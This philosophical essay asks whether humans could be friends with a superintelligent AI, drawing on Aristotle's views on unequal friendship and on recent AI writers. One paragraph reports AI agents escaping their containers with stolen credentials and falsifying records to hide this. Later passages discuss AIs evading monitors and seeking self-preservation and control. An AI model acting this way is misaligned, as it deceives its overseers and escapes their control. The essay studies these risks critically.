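In the passage on distance, Aristotle mentions virtue, vice and resources, and then kings and the wisest men. A superintelligence is by definition far ahead of us in intellect, but the definition doesn't require it to be ahead in power, wealth or virtue.

Present AI systems fall short of the definition, and their abilities are uneven. Danaher's essay for the IEET mentions the objection that robots are superior to us in some ways, such as computation and recognizing faces, but inferior in others. Suleyman credits AI agents of 2026 with "world class hacking capabilities", but skill at hacking doesn't guarantee good judgment about how to use it.

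Aristotle says in VI.8 that young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom deals with particular situations, which people learn about through experience. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, quote part of this passage and infer that programmers cannot write practical wisdom into a machine, which would have to learn it from realistic situations, by acting in them and by imitating people of good character. An AI could therefore be far ahead of us in something like theoretical wisdom (*sophia*) and still lack practical wisdom. Its lead in theoretical wisdom alone could be enough to put it too far above us for friendship, since Aristotle says that people of no account do not expect to be friends with "the best *or* the wisest".

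Greater intellect need not bring power or resources. A Roman senator could own a Greek slave far more learned than he was, and a superintelligence might begin as a company's property, with no money or office of its own. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to hold property and make contracts, so that they and humans have reason to trade. But as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) notes, their proposal leaves out the most advanced systems, because these might have no use for people. An AI that did not need people would be as self-sufficient as a god, whether or not it legally owned anything. Whether an AI ever reaches that position depends as much on laws and safeguards as on its intelligence.

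### Whether it would be better than us

Virtue is the most doubtful of the ways a superintelligence might surpass us. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", so at least one company is explicitly aiming at virtue, but producing it is harder. Berberich and Diepold, who think a machine could learn virtue, warn that it may behave well only in the kinds of situations it encountered in training. Morally extreme situations are rare, so a machine that learned only from real life would need a very long time to encounter enough of them. Staging them safely would make them less realistic, and the lessons might not carry over.

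By Aristotle's standard, good behaviour of this limited kind would not be virtue. He says in II.4 that someone acts virtuously only if he acts from a firm and unchanging character. A man who is honest in the marketplace but cheats at home has learned how to behave in the marketplace, which does not make him half virtuous.

Suleyman describes a case in which AI agents were highly capable but behaved badly. Roughly 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own container, were tasked with getting the highest score they could on a benchmark. They set up a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet using stolen credentials, and falsified records to hide what they had done. We would call this dishonest in human beings. Suleyman cannot quite mean that, since he holds that AIs have no underlying motivations, and vice in Aristotle's sense requires choice. On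 his view, the agents had neither virtue nor vice, so the comparison with human character no longer applies.

Ober and Tasioulas also doubt that the comparison makes sense, but for a different reason. They hold that human morality is rooted in human nature, so a being with a different nature would have a different morality. They point to the Olympian gods, whose conduct is often grotesque by human standards. Berberich and Diepold take the opposite view. They think only humans have acted morally so far because only humans have had the necessary powers of thought, and that a machine with the same capacity for reason and ability to form a character would probably have the same kind of excellence.

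Aristotle gives some support to each. In X.8 he denies that gods make contracts, and in VII.1 he says a god's condition is higher than virtue. Both passages support Ober and Tasioulas. But his gods make no contracts because they have no dealings that require them. An AI that works for people has such dealings regularly, and it can keep or break its word. It has less occasion for temperance about food or courage in battle. Human and artificial character could therefore be comparable in justice and truthfulness, which matter a good deal to friendship, though not in every respect.

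A superintelligence's values might also diverge from ours as it learned more. The essay from Oxford University Press contrasts two views of this. Followers of Hume think that a being can know everything and still want anything, from human happiness to paperclips. Followers of Kant think that rational beings will come to want the same things as they learn more. The essay argues that the Kantian view may not be as comforting as it sounds. To help us reliably, a superintelligence would have to understand from the inside what it is to have goals and see them fail. Such a being would be a rational agent, and its values might converge on a purpose in which human beings do not matter.

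The understanding that would make a superintelligence capable of friendship might also lead it to care about different things than humans do. A friendship between them would then fail Aristotle's test in IX.3, where old friends part because they no longer approve of and enjoy the same things.

A superintelligence would also be too distant from us for friendship if its character were much worse than ours, because Aristotle lists vice among the gaps that end friendship. Friendship has its best chance if humans and the AI are roughly alike in character, and nobody yet knows how to bring that about.

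### Whether one great gap is enough

Aristotle's list of gaps ends with "or anything else" in Harris Rackham's *Nicomachean Ethics* and with "or in any other respect" in F. H. Peters's version, *Of friendship between unequal persons and its rule of proportion*. He cannot mean this literally. A pocket calculator is incomparably better than its owner at long division, but if it could love him, that would be a poor reason to rule out their friendship. The gap has to be in something that friends love each other for, something they share, or something that gives people their standing.

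Being better at one game would not put a machine too far above us for friendship. If a chess program always beats me, I can stop playing chess with it and talk about something else. But a superintelligence would be far ahead in nearly everything that people do with their minds, so changing the subject would rarely help. This matters for friendship because Aristotle says that human beings live together by sharing conversation and thought.

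If Aspasius is right about VIII.6, greater virtue can make up for lesser power, and humans who were more virtuous than a superintelligence might be its friends even though it was cleverer. On the rival reading, a good man befriends a more powerful man only if the more powerful man is also more virtuous. A good person might then be friends with a superintelligence of excellent character, but not with one of mediocre character.

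The two readings thus have opposite implications for what sort of character would help, but neither does much to make friendship possible across a very great gap. Suppose the AI's lead in intellect is 1,000 to 1, and that virtue and intellect can offset each other at all, which Aristotle has reasons to deny. Humans would then need a lead in virtue of about the same size to restore the balance. But a gap in virtue that large is also on Aristotle's list of gaps that end friendship, so offsetting can preserve a friendship only when the inequalities in both respects are moderate.

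Friendships of utility are partly an exception, because they often form between opposites. They depend less on the size of the gap than on whether the superior still wants something from the other. A superintelligence that needed people to run its power stations would have a use for them, but that use could end if it learned to run the stations itself.

Aristotle's emphasis on equality, which some readers may find excessive, still leaves room for difference, since two people can be very unlike without either being above the other. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) draws on the French philosopher Alain Badiou, for whom love is built from difference and gets its meaning partly from the risk that it will fail. Aristotle could agree about difference, but he sees a great distance in worth as an obstacle to friendship. That distance also wouldn't create the risk Badiou has in mind, because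 a being that needed nothing from us would have little to lose if things went badly.

### A god, a parent or a king

Aristotle thinks some friendships can survive a very wide gap. A father is far above his five-year-old son in almost every way, and a good king is above his subjects in every good, yet Aristotle counts both relationships as friendships of superiority. His passage on distance applies to a superintelligence only if the superintelligence is more like the gods than like a father or a king.

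The gap between father and son narrows as the son grows up, until they can talk as two adults, but the gap between people and AI would probably widen, because human abilities change slowly while developers keep improving their systems. Flannery takes VIII.7 to imply that rational beings become less capable of friendship with human beings as they become more divine. If so, people might be on friendly terms with an early system and lose its friendship as later versions improved, much as Aristotle's better man outgrows his childhood friend.

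*The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* quotes Anthropic's constitution as saying that the company's relationship to Claude "has analogies to parents raising a child". If a superintelligence is the child, then in Aristotle's terms it would owe its makers a debt it could never repay, because they gave it existence. The gods, by contrast, owe us nothing. But a superintelligence could owe this debt without feeling affection, and Aristotle thinks that a craftsman loves his work more than it would love him if it came to life. Being a god's parent also doesn't keep the two together. When Aristotle imagines Heracles' mother choosing for her son to become a god, he assumes that she will have to do without his company.

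The comparison with a king depends less on distance. Aristotle's good king has a friendship with his subjects because he needs nothing from them and looks after them for their own good. A superintelligence that governed or advised people in this spirit could have something similar, if it really wished them well. It would also know far more about its subjects than any king could, because it would have learned from a vast amount of human writing. This would distinguish it from the god of *Eudemian Ethics* VII.12, who thinks only of himself.

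A king, however, is a human being who lives in the city he rules. Ober and Tasioulas cite Aristotle's remark in *Politics* I.2 that whoever can live well outside a community is either a beast or a god. An AI that did not need human society would belong with the gods, even if it chose to be kind. It would most resemble the gods of ordinary Greek religion, who knew about human beings and sometimes favoured them but did not need them.

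Aristotle supports his claim about distance by observing that people far below a god or a king do not even claim to be their friends. Many people today do claim a close tie with AI, which is one piece of evidence against him. Islam cites a survey of 2,969 American adults in which about a quarter of the young adults had used AI to imitate romantic interactions, and describes a man who proposed marriage to a chatbot called Sol while living with his family.

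However, these people are probably not claiming to be friends with a superior. A chatbot is always available, agrees readily and makes no demands, much like Aristotle's flatterer, who takes the inferior position. Klingsheim adds that companies have a commercial motive to make AIs that "hook" people. Users who feel more important than the chatbot would not see it as far above them, so their attachment is weak evidence of how people would feel toward an AI that was plainly their superior.

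### If the argument holds, and if it fails

If an AI cannot wish anyone well, greater intelligence makes friendship with it neither more nor less possible. A lonely user who thinks such an AI is too intelligent to care about him would be wrong about the reason, because a less intelligent one would not care about him either.

If an AI can instead wish people well but still surpasses them only in some areas, Aristotle's passage on distance would not rule out friendship. A mathematician could relate to it roughly as a student relates to a gifted teacher, and could ask whether they care about the same questions. Klingsheim's worry about ownership would then be more pressing than Aristotle's worry about distance.

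If an AI were ahead of humans in nearly every kind of thinking, complete friendship between them would probably be impossible even if humans kept all the power, because they could not share the activities that matter most to each. Friendships of utility might continue for as long as the AI needed something. If it came to need nothing, those would end too, and humans could no more claim its friendship than a Greek farmer could claim that of Zeus. The possible exception is a friendship like the one between a good king and his subjects, which would depend on the AI's goodwill and very little on the size of the gap.

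The argument is therefore weakest where it assumes that a superintelligence could wish us well. Someone who grants that assumption will find the rest hard to reject, at least for complete friendship, because a superintelligence is by definition very far from us in what Aristotle says human friends chiefly share.

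## What relations could remain with a far superior AI

A superintelligence could be kind to people and still be too far above them for complete friendship. Aristotle allows some ties between very unequal parties, such as a good king and his subjects, and recent writers on AI have proposed others. This section assumes that the AI wishes people well and is far superior to them.

### Loving far more than one is loved

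The rule of proportional affection seems easy for humans to follow, since they need only love the AI more than it loves them. They could never match its knowledge or the help it gives, but they could offer it affection.

If an AI's worth is 1,000 times a woman's, Aristotle's rule of proportional love requires her to love it 1,000 times as much as it loves her. The more it loves her, the less able she is to return the love the rule requires. An AI as devoted to her as a good father is to his son would therefore break the rule, and it could keep the rule only by becoming almost indifferent to her. Even then the two would not be friends, because exactly proportional love is not enough for friendship when the difference in worth is so great.

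Some people already feel great devotion to AI companions without knowing whether the AI feels any in return. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* describes users who wear engagement rings and tell their children about the relationship. One user could not stop crying when an AI husband of ten months began responding coldly after the company changed the model.

In the chapter's next example, Brad, a rich and lonely novelist, buys a far better companion, a superintelligent one, for five million dollars, with a lifetime warranty and a full refund if he changes his mind within two years. The chapter argues that the law should still not let him marry it. Marriage makes each partner vulnerable to the other, whereas a relationship that depends on corporate policy and payments is "a subscription rather than a bond tested by time".

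Mutual goodwill matters more than equal vulnerability, which Aristotle does not require of friends, as the example of the good king shows. If Brad's companion wishes him well, Brad's devotion is part of a real relationship that resembles the friendship of human beings toward gods, though he has no standing to claim a friend's love. If the companion does not wish him well, Brad's love cannot make up for that, however strong it is.

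### Being useful to it

Friends of utility need not love each other much, but each must have something the other wants. Aydin Mohseni argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that people should not expect to stay useful enough to a very capable AI. "Mutualism" is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners, and an AI is "aligned" to the degree that it cares how well humans do. The argument is:

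1. Human–AI mutualism lasts only while humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. Humans are better off than before only if they have enough leverage over the AI or it is sufficiently aligned with them.
3. As AI becomes more capable, humans lose that leverage.
4. So, as AI becomes more capable, mutualism lasts only while the AI stays sufficiently aligned.
5. The AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned versions of it reliably suffer some penalty.
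6. So, as AI becomes more capable, mutualism lasts only while misaligned versions reliably suffer some penalty.

Mohseni defines mutualism so that the first premise is true, and derives the claims about leverage and penalties from a mathematical model. The loss of leverage is an assumption.

In the model, humans and an AI bargain over how to divide one unit of resources. Each side is guaranteed only what it would have if the bargaining failed. For humans, this may be less than they had before AI, because an AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials even if it never attacked them.

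The AI produces its full output only if humans get enough to keep working and to maintain their institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces a fraction of that output, and this fraction is called its independence. The fraction is 0 if the AI can produce nothing without people, and 1 if it loses nothing when they stop cooperating. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most the share of resources that their cooperation is worth to it, which is 1 minus its independence.

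Suppose AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive. By Mohseni's formula, people then need a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. An uncaring AI will leave them that much only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. Its capability makes no difference, because greater capability raises its output with and without people by the same proportion.

Even an AI that depends on people may give them less than they need. Suppose a tenth of the resources is enough to keep them working, and they would get even less by refusing. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will then give them about a tenth. On the model's scale, their welfare falls from roughly 0.63 before AI to roughly 0.39.

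People also have leverage if they can impose a loss on the AI when cooperation breaks down. But the more the AI can produce, the less a given loss matters to it. An AI that shares only because of this threat would do better if there were no people, so Mohseni does not count the relationship as a mutualism.

Mohseni argues against writers who hope that the relationship will stay good for humans whatever the AI cares about. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and people will use it where its advantage is greatest. Mohseni answers that this shows only that people add something. What they add must also be worth more than the share they need, and the AI must be unable to get it from someone else. If several groups can supply the same thing, they bid the price down until each gets no more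 than it would with no deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips might therefore keep its leverage long after everyone else had lost theirs.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subservient because humans set its goals. Mohseni replies that most people would then depend on how much those who control the AI care about them. The economist Robin Hanson trusts laws that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own. But if humans have no leverage left, enforcement would have to come from another AI, whose care for humans would matter just as much, or from a constraint inside the AI itself.

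Very unequal partners sometimes stay together in nature, and Mohseni thinks this is because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A partner that is no longer needed can disappear. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion (the part of a cell that usually supplies energy) after it acquired a chemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

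Aristotle's friends of utility part for much the same reason, but a friendship of utility could outlast a mutualism. Mohseni compares people's lives with what they were before AI, while a friendship of utility requires only that both sides gain from each other now. A translator who lost her business to AI might still earn something by checking its work. She and the AI would be useful to each other, although she was better off before it existed. She would have many reasons to complain, but the relationship could last until the AI needed nothing from her.

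In VIII.13 Aristotle distinguishes friends of utility who agree on terms from those who trust each other to make a fair return. A written agreement would not make the translator much safer because, as Mohseni points out, a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. People might therefore halt an AI's development even when both sides would gain from continuing. Mohseni recommends finding ways to bind AI to future terms while humans can still stop its development.

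If the AI no longer needs people and they cannot threaten it, only its care can keep them as well off as they were. In the model, the AI gives human welfare a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the rest of the weight to its own goal. When people need a fifth of the resources, the weight on their welfare must be at least 0.24 for an AI with a capability of 1, 0.76 for a capability of 10, and 0.97 for a capability of 100, according to Mohseni's formula. The more capable the AI is, the more of its own goal it gives up by leaving resources to people. The figures depend on the choice of units, and the required weight approaches 1 only if the AI's own goal is insatiable. If the AI could have enough of what it wanted, it would need to care much less about people to keep them as well off.

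Competition among AIs could also erode this care. If AIs that keep more resources spread faster, one that leaves people 20 percent of its resources will spread more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. Suppose monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take 30 percent of the resources of each one they catch. A selfish AI then expects to lose 15 percent, which is less than the 20 percent a caring AI gives away, so the selfish ones take over.

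The weakest premise is that people would lose their leverage, because even a brilliant AI might still need them to maintain its hardware, and new tasks for them might keep appearing. But Mohseni shows that people can't rely on usefulness alone if the AI stops needing them. The relationship then depends on the AI's goodwill.

### A mother or a good king

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects any smart AI to acquire the goals of staying alive and getting more control. He therefore thinks people should build AI to care for them instead of trying to dominate it, saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He said the only model we have of a less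 intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

Maternal care could survive a distance that ends the other relationships. A mother doesn't love her baby for being useful or in proportion to its worth, and the mothers Aristotle describes in VIII.8 love without any return. Hinton also argues that this care would last, because most superintelligent mothers would not want us to die and so would not want to remove their maternal instinct.

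That reason works only if the AI cares about people, and Hinton has admitted that he doesn't know how to make it care, according to Entrepreneur. Present systems are not much like mothers. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that "their main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal they have been given. *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he questioned, at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, whether protective care could last in systems that can change their own code.

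A writer for TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice are feminine. This is a fair criticism of the image, and it could also apply to Aristotle's example of mothers. It does not affect the proposal, because a father or a good king can also care for people far below him.

ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes the idea of AI as a mother looking after a helpless baby, instead of an obedient assistant. Aristotle would object that adults, unlike babies, could understand what the AI did for them and be grateful from the start, but would never grow up to be its equals. A good king is a closer model, because his subjects are adults and he goes on ruling them.

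In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. His objection applies to kings as much as to mothers. It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to consider the weaker party's interests as the weaker party sees them. A person can therefore be dominated by someone who never interferes, or who interferes only to help.

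A friendly AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow grants that AI can be a useful tool of this kind, but says that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can check it. Citizens can overthrow a government that ignores them, but most writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would have to rely on it to keep doing what they asked.

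Sparrow thinks that even a guarantee that the AI will never want to harm people would not make them free, because the AI could still harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to, and Sparrow doubts that such a being would be a genuine agent. Friendship faces a related difficulty, since Aristotle says that loving in return involves choice, and goodwill that the AI's makers had locked in might not be a friend's goodwill. This difficulty is less serious than it looks, because Aristotle also thinks that a good man's character is firm and that he can be relied on not to betray a friend, and nobody concludes from this that he does not choose to be loyal.

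Sparrow and Aristotle disagree mainly about what freedom is. In *Metaphysics* I.2 Aristotle says that a free man exists for his own sake and not for another's. By that standard a good king's subjects are free because he rules for their benefit, while a tyrant's subjects are not. Sparrow judges freedom by what a ruler is able to do, so on his view a good king dominates his people just as a tyrant does. Sparrow's view is more convincing for adults who can govern themselves. Aristotle himself reserves lifelong rule for a man who surpasses everyone else, but a superintelligence might meet that condition.

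Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to pander to it, much as dogs and cats work to please their owners. Aristotle's humble subjects, who do not claim a king's friendship, would probably fail the test too. Their affection would also be hard to trust, since they would have a flatterer's motive to show more than they felt.

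The objection is compatible with the AI's care being real and with people being grateful for it. People can have good reason to avoid a relationship even if it is a friendship of superiority in Aristotle's sense. The strength of that reason depends more on power than on intelligence. If people could switch off a caring superintelligence or refuse its help, it would not dominate them, even if it were far more intelligent than they are.

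### Asking for less equality

Other philosophers avoid the problem by requiring less equality between friends. Danaher's essay for the IEET lists four common conditions for the best kind of friendship: friends must share values and interests, be honest with each other, meet in varied circumstances and see themselves as on an equal footing. The last condition means that neither may think itself superior, because that would get in the way of sharing.

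Danaher's condition seems easier to meet than Aristotle's, because it concerns what friends think of each other and not what they are worth. But a superintelligence would know that it was far ahead of us unless it was mistaken, and it could not pretend otherwise without breaking the condition of honesty. It could perhaps regard people as its equals in dignity but not in ability, as a brilliant doctor may regard her patients. That would meet Danaher's condition, but only because the condition would no longer concern the sort of distance that Aristotle had in mind.

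In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, Danaher requires only imperfect equality between friends. Ryland (2021) explains the argument in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*. Human friends differ in dexterity and sociability, and robots are likewise better than us at some things and worse at others. Ryland objects that an iPhone would also meet this standard, and that robots differ from us in moral, legal and social status as well as in ability. The argument also fails for a superintelligence, which would be better than us at nearly everything that takes thought.

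Ryland thinks friendship comes in degrees and requires only mutual goodwill. Empathy, shared activities, special duties, honesty and equality are optional, but the more of them a friendship has, the stronger it is. In Ryland's example, Bill is a colleague with whom one shares work and after-work drinks, and Sam is an old friend with whom one also shares empathy and special duties. Both are friends, but Sam is a closer one. On this view, a person and a kind superintelligence would be friends to at least a small degree, however great the distance between them.

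Ryland argues that friendship does not require equality, pointing to people who become friends despite differences of class, education or race, like the teenagers in the film *The Breakfast Club*. These examples count against the view that friends must be social equals, but not against Aristotle, who rules out friendship only across very great gaps. The gaps between the teenagers, who attend the same school and are in the same detention, are not that great.

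In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) define friendship as a relationship in which both parties have positive intentions and most of their interactions are rewarding. They offer a better counterexample to the objection that humans and AI are too unequal, citing friendships between people with severe intellectual disabilities and people without them, which they regard as real, valuable and good for both. They add that dogs may be friends too.

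These human friendships are surely real, so a large gap in intellect does not always end friendship. Aristotle would have trouble accepting this, because he thinks that human beings live together by sharing conversation and thought. But part of his view can be defended, because such friends do share a lot. They can enjoy the same meal or song, miss each other, and comfort each other when someone dies. A superintelligence might share little of this with us. If so, the lack of a common life would prevent friendship, and its superior intellect would matter only as far as it caused that lack.

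Munn and Weijers also argue that AI will soon know more than we do, learn faster and understand emotions, making it at least our equal in these respects. This addresses the worry that AI is beneath us, but not the opposite worry, because the progress that brings AI up to our level can also take it far beyond.

The sociologist Margaret Archer bases friendship on working together instead of on likeness. She imagines a medical researcher, Homer, whose AI assistant, Ali, helps him study a lethal tumour. At first Ali only analyses large sets of data. When Homer suspects that numbers are not enough, Ali finds software for other kinds of evidence, and later rewrites parts of its own programming as the project grows. The two come to trust each other because they produce something together that neither could produce alone, and they go on to watch films and discuss football. They need not have the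 same motive, since Homer may be working on the tumour because it killed his mother, which cannot be Ali's reason.

Archer's account usefully corrects the idea that friends must be alike, and it suits an AI with different strengths from ours, but it is much less promising for a superintelligence. If Ali could do all of the research without Homer, their work would no longer be a joint achievement, and this friendship would end for the same reason as a friendship of utility. They could still watch football together if Ali liked the company. Archer also denies that dogs can be our companions, except metaphorically, because we cannot establish that they share any purpose with us. If a superintelligence were as far above us as we are above dogs, she would have the same reason to doubt that we could be its friends.

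Ryland considers the objection that a robot which meets only some of the traditional conditions for friendship is just a "quasi-friend". She answers that the looser conditions apply to human friends too, so a robot that meets them is a friend in the same sense as a human friend is. Hornsby uses "quasi-friend" only for make-believe, so if the AI's goodwill is real, Ryland has the stronger argument.

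Ryland's minimal friendship doesn't refute Aristotle. Aristotle agrees that goodwill can exist across a great distance, and he sometimes uses *philia* broadly enough to cover what Ryland describes. In the distance passage, he denies that people so far apart can claim each other's friendship, and Ryland makes the duties that would support such a claim optional. The two accounts can therefore describe the same relationship and disagree only about its name. Munn and Weijers come closer to refuting Aristotle, because people with intellectual disabilities have friends from whom they can rightly expect loyalty and time.

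The name still has practical consequences. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* points out that people judge behaviour by the relationship in which it occurs, so what is acceptable between a boss and an employee may not be between friends. Someone who calls a kind superintelligence a friend may expect it to confide in her and take her advice. If she thinks of it as a guardian or a good ruler, she will expect it to care for her, but will also want to know who can overrule it.

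### Narrowing the gap

People could try to narrow the gap instead of accepting a wider one. Bülow and Felix (2016), in *On friendship between online equals*, argue that some people who are unequal offline can be equals online, and so can form friendships there that would perhaps be impossible elsewhere. For example, rank and wealth may matter little in an online game. A person and a superintelligence could likewise stick to activities where the AI's superiority mattered less, such as listening to music. That might be enough for a friendship of pleasure, if the AI enjoyed them, but a life limited to such activities would leave out most of what the AI cared about.

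People could also raise their own abilities. Archer regards human enhancement as nothing new, since it includes better nutrition, prostheses and pacemakers. Aristotle's account is somewhat encouraging here, because friends need only be close enough for affection to make up the difference. But if people doubled their abilities while AI became ten times as capable, the ratio between them would be five times as large as before. Those who kept up might leave their old friends behind, as the better man leaves his childhood friend in IX.3. And if they changed so much that they stopped being human, their friends would have Aristotle's reason not to wish that change for them.
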